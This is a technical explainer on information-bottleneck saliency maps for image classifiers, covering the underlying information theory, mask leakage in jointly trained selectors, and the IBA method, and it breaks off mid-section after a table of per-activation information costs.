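# Information-bottleneck saliency maps: measuring in bits what each image region contributes to a prediction

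## Saliency maps, mutual information and the bottleneck objective

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model is usually an image classifier, which takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The parts are then pixels or small regions, and people view the scores as a heatmap over the photograph, mostly to check whether the classifier responds to the object itself or to something that often appears with it, such as the rails under a train.

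Most of these scores have no unit that would allow comparison between maps. Since 2019, several groups have tried to provide one. Their methods replace part of the signal with random noise, keep only what is needed for the prediction, and report how many bits of information still get through. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to VGG-16, a widely used image network, using a photograph of monkeys. Their map shows up to 3 bits per pixel on the monkeys' faces and close to zero on a tree.

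### What the other methods measure

Older methods also produce a heatmap for the monkey photograph, but each computes a different quantity. The simplest uses the gradient, the derivative of the "monkey" score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel got slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients averages that derivative along a straight path from a baseline image (often plain black) to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real and baseline values. These products add up to the difference in the "monkey" score between the two images.

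Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also work backwards from the output, but with modified rules. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU, a unit that sets negative inputs to zero. LRP distributes the output score among the units layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Grad-CAM uses only the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids of activations. It weights each map by its average gradient, sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the input image.

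Other methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. Learned-mask methods use optimisation to find which regions to hide, for instance the smallest area whose removal ruins the prediction. Information-bottleneck methods are closely related to these. Shapley-value methods, which come from game theory, add pixels or regions in random order and assign each one the average change in the score when it is added.

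These quantities differ even for a trivial model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies its two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each input ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives 0 and 1 with a baseline of (1, 0). The gradient and occlusion with zeros both give each input 1, for a total of 2, although the model's output is only 1. All of these results are correct, because each measures something different about the model.

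Saliency methods don't share a common unit. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are in units of the model's output, while a gradient is in output per unit of brightness. If you store the photograph with brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and adjust the network to match, every gradient becomes 255 times smaller while the predictions stay the same. Anyone who wants to combine or compare maps from different methods therefore has to rescale them first. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) notes that in a plain average, the large values of PolyCAM would swamp those of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and mostly yields numbers near zero.

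The rescaling then removes whatever meaning the size of a score had. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of saliency methods, takes absolute values and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a common display recipe that also caps the largest values at the 99th percentile. Suppose the raw gradients for the monkey photograph run from 0 to 0.002, and its Grad-CAM map from 0 to 40. After rescaling, a gradient of 0.0016 and a Grad-CAM value of 32 both become 0.8. The 0.8 gives only a pixel's position within the range of its own map. Scores from the same method can't be compared between photographs either, because rescaling sets the top pixel to 1 even when no pixel mattered much.

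Measuring scores in bits would not make saliency methods agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rank correlation ignores scale, so a shared unit would not raise it. Bits could make the sizes of scores comparable, but they would not show that the right pixels have the high scores.

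### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Take a toy collection of eight photographs, four with a monkey and four without, and draw one at random. Call the photograph $X$ and the label (monkey or no monkey) $Y$. Entropy measures the uncertainty before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Eight equally likely photographs have an entropy of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. The label has an entropy of 1 bit. If only one of the eight photographs showed a monkey, the label's entropy would fall to 0.54 bits, because "no monkey" would be a fairly safe guess.

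Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, $I[Y;Z] = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$. Suppose $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is a detector's flag that is correct for 90% of photographs of each kind. The flag reduces the average uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so it provides 0.531 bits of information. A perfect flag would provide 1 bit, and a coin toss would provide none.

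KL divergence compares two probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}[P\|Q] = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Before the flag, the probabilities of monkey and no monkey are (0.5, 0.5), and after a positive flag they are (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.531 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

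It is no accident that 0.531 turns up twice. Mutual information is an average of KL divergences:

$$I[X;Z] = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}[p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)]$$

Mutual information is the average, over all photographs, of the divergence between the flag's distribution on one photograph and its distribution over the whole collection. All eight photographs give the same divergence here, so each equals the average. In general the divergences differ, and the value for a single image is one term of the average, not a mutual information.

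By the data-processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on the label only through the photograph, then $I[Y;Z] \le I[X;Y]$, and further processing of $Z$ cannot recover what $Z$ has lost. For example, if the 90% flag is sent down a line that itself flips one message in ten, the flag that arrives is wrong 18% of the time, and its information about the label drops from 0.531 bits to 0.320. The same holds for the layers of a network. If every path to the output runs through one layer, no later layer can carry more information about the label than that layer lets through.

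### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of *relevant* information. A transcript of someone speaking has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps the words. The standard theory of lossy compression could describe such a trade only after someone had chosen a measure of distortion, and choosing it amounts to deciding in advance which features matter. Their alternative was to name a second variable, $Y$, and count as relevant whatever helps to predict it. In the notation that the saliency papers use, the task is to find a representation $Z$ of the input that achieves

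$$\max\; I[Y;Z] - \beta\, I[X;Z]$$

The first term rewards information about the label. The second charges for every bit kept about the input, relevant or not, at a price of $\beta$ per bit. The eight photographs make the effect easy to see:

| Representation $Z$ | $I[Y;Z]$ | $I[X;Z]$ | Objective, β = 0.25 | Objective, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the photograph | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | −3.5 |
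| Perfect flag | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 90% flag | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.398 | −0.266 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\beta$ is small but positive, the perfect flag is the best choice because it keeps the label and drops the other 2 bits. When $\beta = 1.5$, the best choice is to keep nothing. The same is true of any data once $\beta$ exceeds 1, because by the data-processing inequality $I[Y;Z]$ can never be larger than $I[X;Z]$. When $\beta = 0$, the full copy and the perfect flag tie, so the objective does not favor compression.

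Increasing $\beta$ has opposite effects in the original paper and in later work on saliency. Tishby and colleagues minimise $I[X;Z] - \beta I[Y;Z]$, so a larger $\beta$ means less compression. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) moves $\beta$ to the $I[X;Z]$ term, which makes it the reciprocal of the original $\beta$ and reverses its effect. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler, 2019) and the saliency work of Schulz and colleagues follow this later convention.

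### A version that a network can optimise

Neither term is easy to compute for real images. The second depends on $p(z)$, the distribution of the representation over all possible inputs, which requires an integral that nobody can compute for photographs. Alemi and colleagues replaced each term with a bound.

Training a decoder, $q(y|z)$, to predict the label from the representation gives a lower bound on the first term, $I[Y;Z]$. The decoder's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q(y|z)$ on the correct label, is the ordinary training loss of a classifier. Because a KL divergence is never negative, $I[Y;Z]$ is at least $H(Y)$ minus this cross-entropy, and $H(Y)$ is fixed by the data. In the toy case, a decoder that puts 90% on the label the flag indicates has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits, and the bound equals the true mutual information of 0.531 bits. If an overconfident decoder puts 99%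 on that label, the bound falls to 0.323 bits, although the flag has not changed.

For the second term they replace $p(z)$ with a simple distribution $r(z)$, such as a standard Gaussian, which gives a variational upper bound. The lemma behind this step, which Tishby and colleagues had already quoted, is that the true $p(z)$ gives the smallest average divergence of all candidates for $r$, so any other choice gives too large a figure. For example, the 90% flag comes up positive half the time, so its true distribution is (0.5, 0.5). Using $r = (0.7, 0.3)$ instead raises the figure from 0.531 bits to 0.657. The excess of 0.126 bits is the divergence of the true distribution from the assumed one.

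Put together, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|z)\big] + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]$$

Both approximations are conservative, since the loss understates the relevant information and overstates the information that passes through the bottleneck. But this makes the second term's value in bits depend on how well the chosen $r$ fits, as well as on the data.

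Alemi and colleagues tested the loss on the MNIST handwritten digits. With $\beta = 10^{-3}$, their network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. When $\beta$ exceeded about $10^{-2}$, the error rate rose sharply. At that point the representation carried less than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart. The best results came when the upper bound on this information was between 10 and 100 bits. The number of bits that pass through a well-performing bottleneck therefore doesn't measure how much information the task requires, since it can be many times the minimum needed to determine the labels.

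### Why there has to be noise

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same photograph always produces the same activations. This makes the second term of the objective, the mutual information between input and layer, unusable. If inputs vary continuously, so do the activations, and a real number known to unlimited precision can hold unlimited information. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the mutual information is then infinite for networks with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions.

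Mutual information is still not very informative when the input is treated as a finite list of images. Almost any setting of the weights gives each image its own activation value, so the activation identifies the image perfectly and the mutual information equals the entropy of the list. In one of Goldfeld and colleagues' examples, which has 4,096 inputs, that is 12 bits (about 8.3 nats) at every layer, both before and after training. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that this holds even for a layer of one neuron. Earlier studies sorted activations into bins and got values that changed during training, but Goldfeld and colleagues show that those curves depend on the bin width.

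Noise blurs the fine differences. Add Gaussian noise to an activation, and two images whose values lie close together become hard to tell apart; the mutual information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that remain distinguishable. The textbook case is the Gaussian channel, in which both the signal and the added noise have a Gaussian distribution:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right)$$

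When signal and noise are equally strong, half a bit gets through. One bit requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, two bits require 15, and three require 63. As the noise approaches zero, the number of bits grows without limit, which is the deterministic case again. If the signal has the same variance but a different distribution, the formula gives an upper bound. Multiplying both signal and noise by 255 leaves their ratio, and therefore the number of bits, unchanged, although the same rescaling altered every gradient.

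The bits from independent channels add up. A location in a feature map has many channels, so the same total of 3 bits could come from one channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 63 or from 256 channels that each have a ratio of about 0.016 and are almost entirely noise.

Some kinds of randomness don't make the mutual information finite. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) prove in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that with continuous inputs, switching units on and off at random leaves the mutual information either infinite or zero. If there is any chance that every unit stays on, the full-precision signal sometimes gets through, which makes the average infinite. Multiplying activations by noise drawn from a continuous distribution keeps the mutual information finite under mild conditions.

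It also matters whether the noise is present during training. Goldfeld and colleagues insist that it be part of the network's normal operation, including training, so that the measurement describes the network people actually use. In their tests on MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the number of validation errors (51, against 50 without noise), while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. Schulz and colleagues instead add noise to a network that was trained without it, so their figure of 3 bits per pixel describes that network with the noise added.

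## Masks trained together with the classifier, and how a mask can give away the answer

Two methods from 2019 avoid this mismatch by training the classifier on masked images from the start. One network receives the whole image and selects which parts to show, and a second network predicts the class from those parts. The two are trained together, so there is a risk that the first network will encode the class in its choice of pixels and the second will learn to read it from there.

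### Learning which pixels to show

In the method of Zhmoginov and colleagues, the mask network outputs a keep-probability $\rho$ for every pixel. A weighted coin toss per pixel then produces a Boolean mask $M$. Kept pixels pass unchanged and all others become zero, with an extra channel marking the kept ones so that the classifier can tell a hidden pixel from a black one. With $X \odot M$ for the masked image, training minimises

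$$\beta\, I[X\odot M; X] - I[X\odot M; Y]$$

This is the bottleneck objective with its sign reversed and the masked image as $Z$. The mask has to be Boolean because dimming a pixel hides nothing. If a mask multiplied a pixel by 0.01, the next layer could multiply it by 100 and recover the exact value.

The first term is the difference between two entropies, $H(X\odot M) - H(X\odot M|X)$. The second is easy to compute because only the coin tosses vary once the image is fixed. Each pixel contributes the entropy of its own coin, which is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$ and falls to 0 when $\rho$ is 0 or 1.

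$H(X\odot M)$ is harder, because it requires the probability of every possible masked image. Zhmoginov and colleagues bound it with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress the masked image into a short random code and reconstruct both the pixels and the mask from it. The negative log-probability of a masked image is at most the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence of the code's distribution from a fixed prior. Averaging this sum over the data gives an upper bound on the entropy, and therefore on the whole first term. The sum is small for masked images the autoencoder can reproduce easily, such as a blank frame or a plain patch, and large for those with fine detail.

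The method does not measure bits per pixel, because the autoencoder's loss applies to the masked image as a whole and the map shows keep-probabilities. The size of the loss also depends on an assumed level of pixel noise, which sets how much pixel errors count relative to mask errors.

Gradient descent can't train the mask through a coin toss, because the toss isn't differentiable. The toss for one pixel is equivalent to drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping the pixel if $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}$ is positive. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces that check with a smooth function, the sigmoid of the sum divided by a temperature. For $\rho = 0.8$ and $u = 0.3$ the sum is 0.54, so the real toss keeps the pixel. The smooth version gives 0.75 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.995 at a temperature of 0.1. Low temperatures bring the mask close to Boolean but make the gradients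 noisy, while high temperatures bias the gradients.

The results were very sensitive to $\beta$. The mask became fully transparent if $\beta$ was too small and closed completely if it was too large. Zhmoginov and colleagues either adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the autoencoder's loss within a chosen range, or switched off the gradient of that loss once the loss fell below a threshold. In both cases, the experimenter sets in advance how much information the mask may let through, and the mask network learns which parts of the image to let through.

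The first tests used images where the part that defined the class was known. In one test, half of the images had a small rectangle added, and the classifier had to distinguish them from the originals. It reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST digits and about 99% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The masks opened around the rectangle and stayed almost closed when there was none. In another test, one small digit defined the class and one or three larger digits were distractors. Most masks showed only the small digit. Test accuracy was usually about 95% with two digits and 90% with four, although in some runs it fell 10 or 20 points below training accuracy.

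### When the mask encodes the class

Zhmoginov and colleagues describe a serious problem with their own training objective, called mask leakage. In a two-class task, the mask network could recognise the class itself, then reveal no pixels for one class and a few uninformative pixels for the other. The classifier would be right every time without seeing the object.

The eight photographs from the previous section show that the objective favours leaking masks. Suppose an honest mask shows the monkey's face when there is one and nothing otherwise. The four faces differ, so each also identifies its photograph, and the masked image carries 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. A leaking mask shows one pixel of a black border that all eight photographs share when there is a monkey, and nothing otherwise. Its masked image carries 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, like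 the perfect flag. At $\beta = 0.25$, in the form where higher is better, the honest mask scores 0.5 and the leaking mask 0.75. Including the mask's shape in the information penalty doesn't prevent leakage, because any masked image that determines the label must carry that 1 bit anyway.

One remedy is to limit the receptive field, the area of the image that affects the mask at each point, to about the size of the feature that defines the class. The other is to enlarge the mask at random before classification. The objective still charges for the original mask $M$, but the classifier receives a larger mask $M'$:

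$$\beta\, I[X\odot M; X] - I[X\odot M'; Y]$$

Revealing extra pixels at random keeps the evidence that was already visible, but it can disrupt a code in which the mask signals the class through its choice of pixels. If a mask reveals a certain border pixel only in photographs of monkeys, the classifier can use that pixel's visibility to identify them. Once the pixel may also be revealed at random in any photograph, its visibility no longer reliably indicates a monkey.

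To test this, Zhmoginov and colleagues combined the digits 0 to 4 with four solid rectangles, or "anchors", which carried no information about the digit. Without enlargement, the learned masks mostly showed anchors and often avoided the digit, yet the classifier was about 99% accurate. When they opened random rectangles in these masks, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Fine-tuning the classifier on the altered masks raised accuracy on the worst digit to 70.3%, perhaps because part of the code survived or because the new openings revealed parts of the digit. When they used enlargement throughout training, the masks concentrated on the digits and average accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit.

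Leakage also appeared in SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits in each number. With a moderate information budget, the masks opened around the digits. With a smaller one, they often turned into stripes, alternating open and closed lines that take few bits to encode. With a still smaller budget, the masks covered the digits and left the plain wall around them open, because sharp edges take more bits to encode than wall and the shape of the covered area was enough to count the digits. The fraction of the image left open predicted the count with 59% accuracy, only 3 points below the classifier that received the whole masked image. Random enlargement moved nearly all the masks back to the digits.

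Such a mask can solve the stated problem well and still mislead a reader who expects it to mark what matters. The objective penalises detail, so if a detailed region and a plain one both determine the answer, a mask that keeps the plain one scores better.

Zhmoginov and colleagues also tried to prevent leakage entirely by replacing the second term with $I[X\odot M; Y|M]$, the information that the visible pixels add about the class once the mask's shape is known. If the shape alone determines the class, this term is zero. On the anchor images, the new objective gave 94% accuracy, with masks that covered the digits and had almost the same shape for every class. It failed on the added rectangles, where the masks opened at the border and stayed nearly closed in the centre. The sensible mask for that task opens only when there is a rectangle, so its shape reveals the class and the new term is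 zero.

### Continuous masks for chest X-rays

Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2019), in *InfoMask*, wanted to locate pneumonia in chest X-rays using only image-level labels. Their encoder computes an attention map and uses it to compute a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ at each location. The method draws a value $z$ from the corresponding Gaussian, maps it to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ and sets negative results to zero. The resulting mask is zero in some areas and has continuous positive values elsewhere.

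The information penalty is the KL divergence of each Gaussian from a standard one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)\ \text{nats}$$

For example, a location with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ is assigned about 3.3 bits. This counts information before the threshold, including some that never reaches the classifier. The map of bits therefore differs from the mask, and even a location with zero bits can be open, because its $z$ is pure noise, which would still exceed a threshold of 0.5 half of the time.

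Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compared the masks with boxes drawn by hand around the diseased areas. On average, 44% of the area that InfoMask marked lay inside a box, against 34% for the best competitor, Grad-CAM applied to a much larger network, and 12% for Grad-CAM on their own baseline network. Without the penalty, the same model reached only 19%. InfoMask also missed 80% of the boxed area, so it tended to mark only a small part of the disease. Agreement with the boxes is some evidence against a mask that merely encodes the diagnosis, because an arbitrary code need not fall on the lungs. The paper does not test directly for such a code.

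### Leakage in other methods that select features

Leakage can occur without the bottleneck objective. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together and limit the number of features shown, without penalizing information. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for such a method shows at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input and encodes the class in its choice of feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the position of a single pixel can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

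Masks trained jointly with the classifier can give away the answer in practice. L2X, a widely used method that trains them this way, classified digits with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image. To check whether the pixels themselves contained the evidence, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel stayed visible with probability ½, regardless of the content. EVAL-X can't learn to identify the digit from the mask, because its training masks carry no information about the digit. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way and then fits the selector to it. To isolate the effect of joint training, they also tested BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

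| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X's accuracy on the pixels that L2X chose was little better than guessing among ten digits. INVASE, another joint method, optimised poorly on these images and picked much the same pixels for every digit, so not all of its drop in accuracy is due to masks giving away the answer.

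The exact figure for L2X should be treated with some caution. A random mask on 784 pixels almost always leaves between 350 and 435 visible, so the evaluator is almost never trained on a single-pixel image and has to extrapolate. However, Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with models trained separately for each subset of features and found similar results. In any case, one pixel should not be enough to identify a handwritten digit 96% of the time.

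Joint training can also leave an important feature out of the mask. In the synthetic data used to test REAL-X, one variable decided which group of other variables determined the label. A jointly trained selector can leave out the deciding variable and show only the relevant group, because the predictor can learn to apply the right rule based on which group it receives. The joint methods selected the deciding variable for between 24% and 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, whereas REAL-X always selected it.

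The same pattern appeared when the task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. L2X and BASE-X were 74% to 75% accurate with their own predictors but 52% to 54% accurate with EVAL-X, which is close to chance on a nearly balanced set. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the joint methods had average ranks from 2.29 to 3.57.

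### What changes when the method knows the label

In the anchor test and in L2X, the selector receives only the image. Many saliency methods also receive a class, because they explain the score of that class in particular. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these class-dependent and show that they can leak in a stronger sense. If $x_S$ denotes the features shown, the question is whether the correct label can be more probable, on average, given a part of the input than given all of it:

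$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y|x_S)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y|x)\big]$$

If a method selects features without knowing the label, those features can't carry more information about the label than the full input does. The label affects the selection only through the input, so the data-processing inequality gives $I[Y; X_S] \le I[Y; X]$. A method that knows the true label can exceed this bound, and the proof uses an example with two features. The first, $x_1$, is uniform between 0 and 1, the second, $x_2$, is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The explanation may show only one feature. It shows $x_1$ when $x_1$ supports the true label and the uninformative $x_2$ when it doesn't.

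For an input with $x_1 = 0.2$, label 1 has a probability of 0.35. If the true label is 0, the explanation includes $x_1$, and label 0 has a probability of 0.65, the same as with the full input. If the true label is 1, the explanation omits $x_1$, and the probability of label 1 rises from 0.35 to 0.5. The selection therefore never lowers the true label's probability and sometimes raises it. Averaged over all inputs, the two features together provide 0.062 bits about the label, while the single selected feature appears to provide 0.207 bits. The extra bits come from the label, because the selection depends on it.

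In the 2023 paper, Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of readmission might appear to have an 80% chance. Using the model's predicted label instead of the true one restores the limit on average, because the prediction depends only on the input. But for an individual patient, the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

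They tested ten methods on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When the methods received the true label, many of the class-dependent ones gave higher scores for a subset of features than for the full input. Methods designed to keep the probabilities of all labels close to their full-input values rarely did this, and then only slightly. This suggests that estimation error explains little of the excess. With predicted labels, the methods that preserve all label probabilities did better on average on the electrocardiograms and retinal images, but class-dependent methods did better on the notes.

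A label-blind method's selection can't tell more about the class than the full input does. The leaking anchor masks and the one-pixel explanations from L2X both stay within this limit. L2X's accuracy is 96.0%, below the 97.8% of a classifier that sees every pixel. An accuracy above that of the full input is therefore a warning sign, but an accuracy below it doesn't show that the visible pixels hold the evidence. IBA is class-dependent because it fits its noise to one named class, so its accuracy after fitting needs the same care.

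Leakage can also occur without a trained mask. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, applied twelve ordinary saliency methods to networks that had learned small logical rules built from AND, OR and XOR, with some irrelevant inputs as a baseline. They found that the order of the scores can carry information about the class. This is a problem for tests that remove features by rank and then retrain a classifier on what is left.

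### Training a classifier whose evidence is localised

Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, uses the bottleneck idea to change the classifier so that its predictions depend less on the background. During training, the method computes how each pixel affects the concentration of the class probabilities, measured as half the sum of their squares. For two classes, this is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.41 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. A fixed formula turns these pixel sensitivities into a soft mask. One penalty reduces the variation of the sensitivities outside the mask, and a second term encourages images that look alike inside the mask to have similar sensitivities there. After training, the mask is dropped and the classifier receives whole images as usual. The classifier never has to classify a masked image, so encoding the class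 in the mask's shape would not help it.

Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points, although some settings were run only once, so it's unclear how much of their gain is chance. Shu then applied unchanged saliency methods to the new classifiers. The average Insertion score, which tracks the output as pixels are added from highest-scoring to lowest, improved in all 12 combinations tested on three sets of bird, pet and dog photographs. Deletion, which removes pixels in the same order, got worse in 9 of the 12. In one Insertion test, a random mask produced 3.2 points of the full method's 10.7-point gain, so part of the effect doesn't depend on finding the right region. Training took about 2.4 times as long.

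Shu states that the method doesn't estimate the classical bottleneck quantities, and its training penalties are not in bits. Its aim also differs from that of a saliency method. If an existing classifier used the rails to label a photograph "train", a saliency map should show them. Shu's method would train a new classifier that might rely on the rails less, and a map of the new classifier wouldn't explain the old one's prediction. The mask networks of Zhmoginov and colleagues have the same limitation, since their maps describe a classifier that learned from masked images.

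## Adding noise inside a trained network: the IBA method

Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), the method behind the monkey map with 3 bits per pixel, explains an already trained classifier. Schulz and colleagues keep all of its weights, add noise to the output of one layer, and search for a noise pattern that removes as much information as possible while the classifier still recognises the chosen class. The classifier never trains on the noisy features, so, unlike L2X's predictor, it cannot learn a code based on the mask's shape. But the search uses the class, so the choice of mask can still bring in information about the label.

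### The noise layer

The noise has to go into a layer where each location still corresponds to a part of the photograph. In VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues chose conv4_1, a convolutional layer about halfway through the network. ResNet-50 is deeper and has shortcuts that carry activations past some layers. There they chose the end of the conv3 block, where the shortcut has rejoined the main path, so nothing can bypass the noise. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, both layers output a grid of 28 × 28 locations with 512 channels each, or 401,408 activations in total.

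The method next estimates which values each activation usually takes. It runs a large sample of images through the classifier and records a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every channel at every location. According to *IBA.pytorch*, the documentation of the released code, 10,000 images usually give decent estimates.

Noise then replaces part of the signal. If $R$ is the layer's output for one photograph, the later layers receive

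$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Each activation has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at 0 the later layers receive a random value that is typical of that activation but unrelated to the photograph. Suppose an activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and its value for the monkey photograph is 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the later layers receive a random value centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

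Zhmoginov and colleagues needed a Boolean mask because a later layer can undo dimming by scaling the values back up. IBA's mask can be continuous because a layer that multiplied $Z$ by 100 would multiply the noise as well. A continuous mask is also easier to fit. $Z$ changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so gradient descent can adjust $\lambda$ directly, without a smooth approximation to random Boolean sampling.

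The equation weakens the signal as it adds noise because the later layers were trained on activations with a certain variance, and simply adding noise would increase it. If $\lambda$ is the same for every photograph, $Z$ keeps the original variance only when $\lambda$ is 0 or 1. At 0.5, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the original variance, so $Z$ has only half of it. Schulz and colleagues point out that the mask also depends on the photograph, so $\lambda$ and $R$ can be correlated, which shifts both the mean and the variance of $Z$.

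To find the mask, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$ for the class to be explained. The second, $\mathcal{L}_I$, estimates how much information gets through the noise. Gradients flow back through the classifier to the mask, and only the mask changes.

### An upper bound on the information

The quantity to estimate is the mutual information between the layer's output and its noisy version:

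$$I[R;Z] = \mathbb{E}_R\, D_{KL}[P(Z|R)\,\|\,P(Z)]$$

$P(Z|R)$ is easy to write down because only the Gaussian noise varies once the photograph and the mask are fixed, so each element of $Z$ is Gaussian. $P(Z)$, the distribution over all photographs, is as hard to compute as $p(z)$ was for Alemi and colleagues, so Schulz and colleagues also replace it with a $Q(Z)$ in which every activation is an independent Gaussian with its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

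To see what the replacement does, split the logarithm inside the divergence in two:

$$\log\frac{p(z|r)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{p(z|r)}{q(z)} - \log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

Now average both sides over $R$ and $Z$. The first term on the right becomes the average divergence of $P(Z|R)$ from $Q(Z)$, which is the information loss $\mathcal{L}_I$. The second doesn't contain $r$, so it becomes the divergence of $P(Z)$ from $Q(Z)$. Moving it to the other side gives

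$$\mathcal{L}_I = I[R;Z] + D_{KL}[P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)]$$

The last term can't be negative, so $\mathcal{L}_I$ is a variational upper bound on the mutual information. For a single Gaussian activation with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the bound is 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information, from the Gaussian channel formula, is 0.5 bits.

Schulz and colleagues argue that a Gaussian $Q$ is reasonable because the outputs of convolutional layers tend to be roughly Gaussian. They concede that the activations are not independent, but this only increases the overestimate. Assuming independence also makes a map possible, because it turns $\mathcal{L}_I$ into a sum with a separate term for each activation. To explain one photograph, the method computes these terms from that photograph's activations, without averaging over $R$.

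### What one activation costs

The cost of an activation depends on its mask value and on its standardised value, $z = (r-\mu)/\sigma$, which counts how many standard deviations it lies from its mean. In these units $Q$ is a standard Gaussian, and the noisy activation has a mean of $\lambda z$ and a standard deviation of $1-\lambda$. The formula for InfoMask's penalty in the previous section covers exactly this case and gives

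$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 z^2\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{nats}$$

For an activation exactly at its mean, with $\lambda = 0.5$, this is 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.318 nats, or 0.46 bits. The activation in the earlier example had a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a value of 4, so $z = 2$. That adds another 0.5 nats and brings the cost to 1.18 bits. The table gives the cost in bits for other values:

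| Mask value λ | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.95 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 6.63 | 8.75 |

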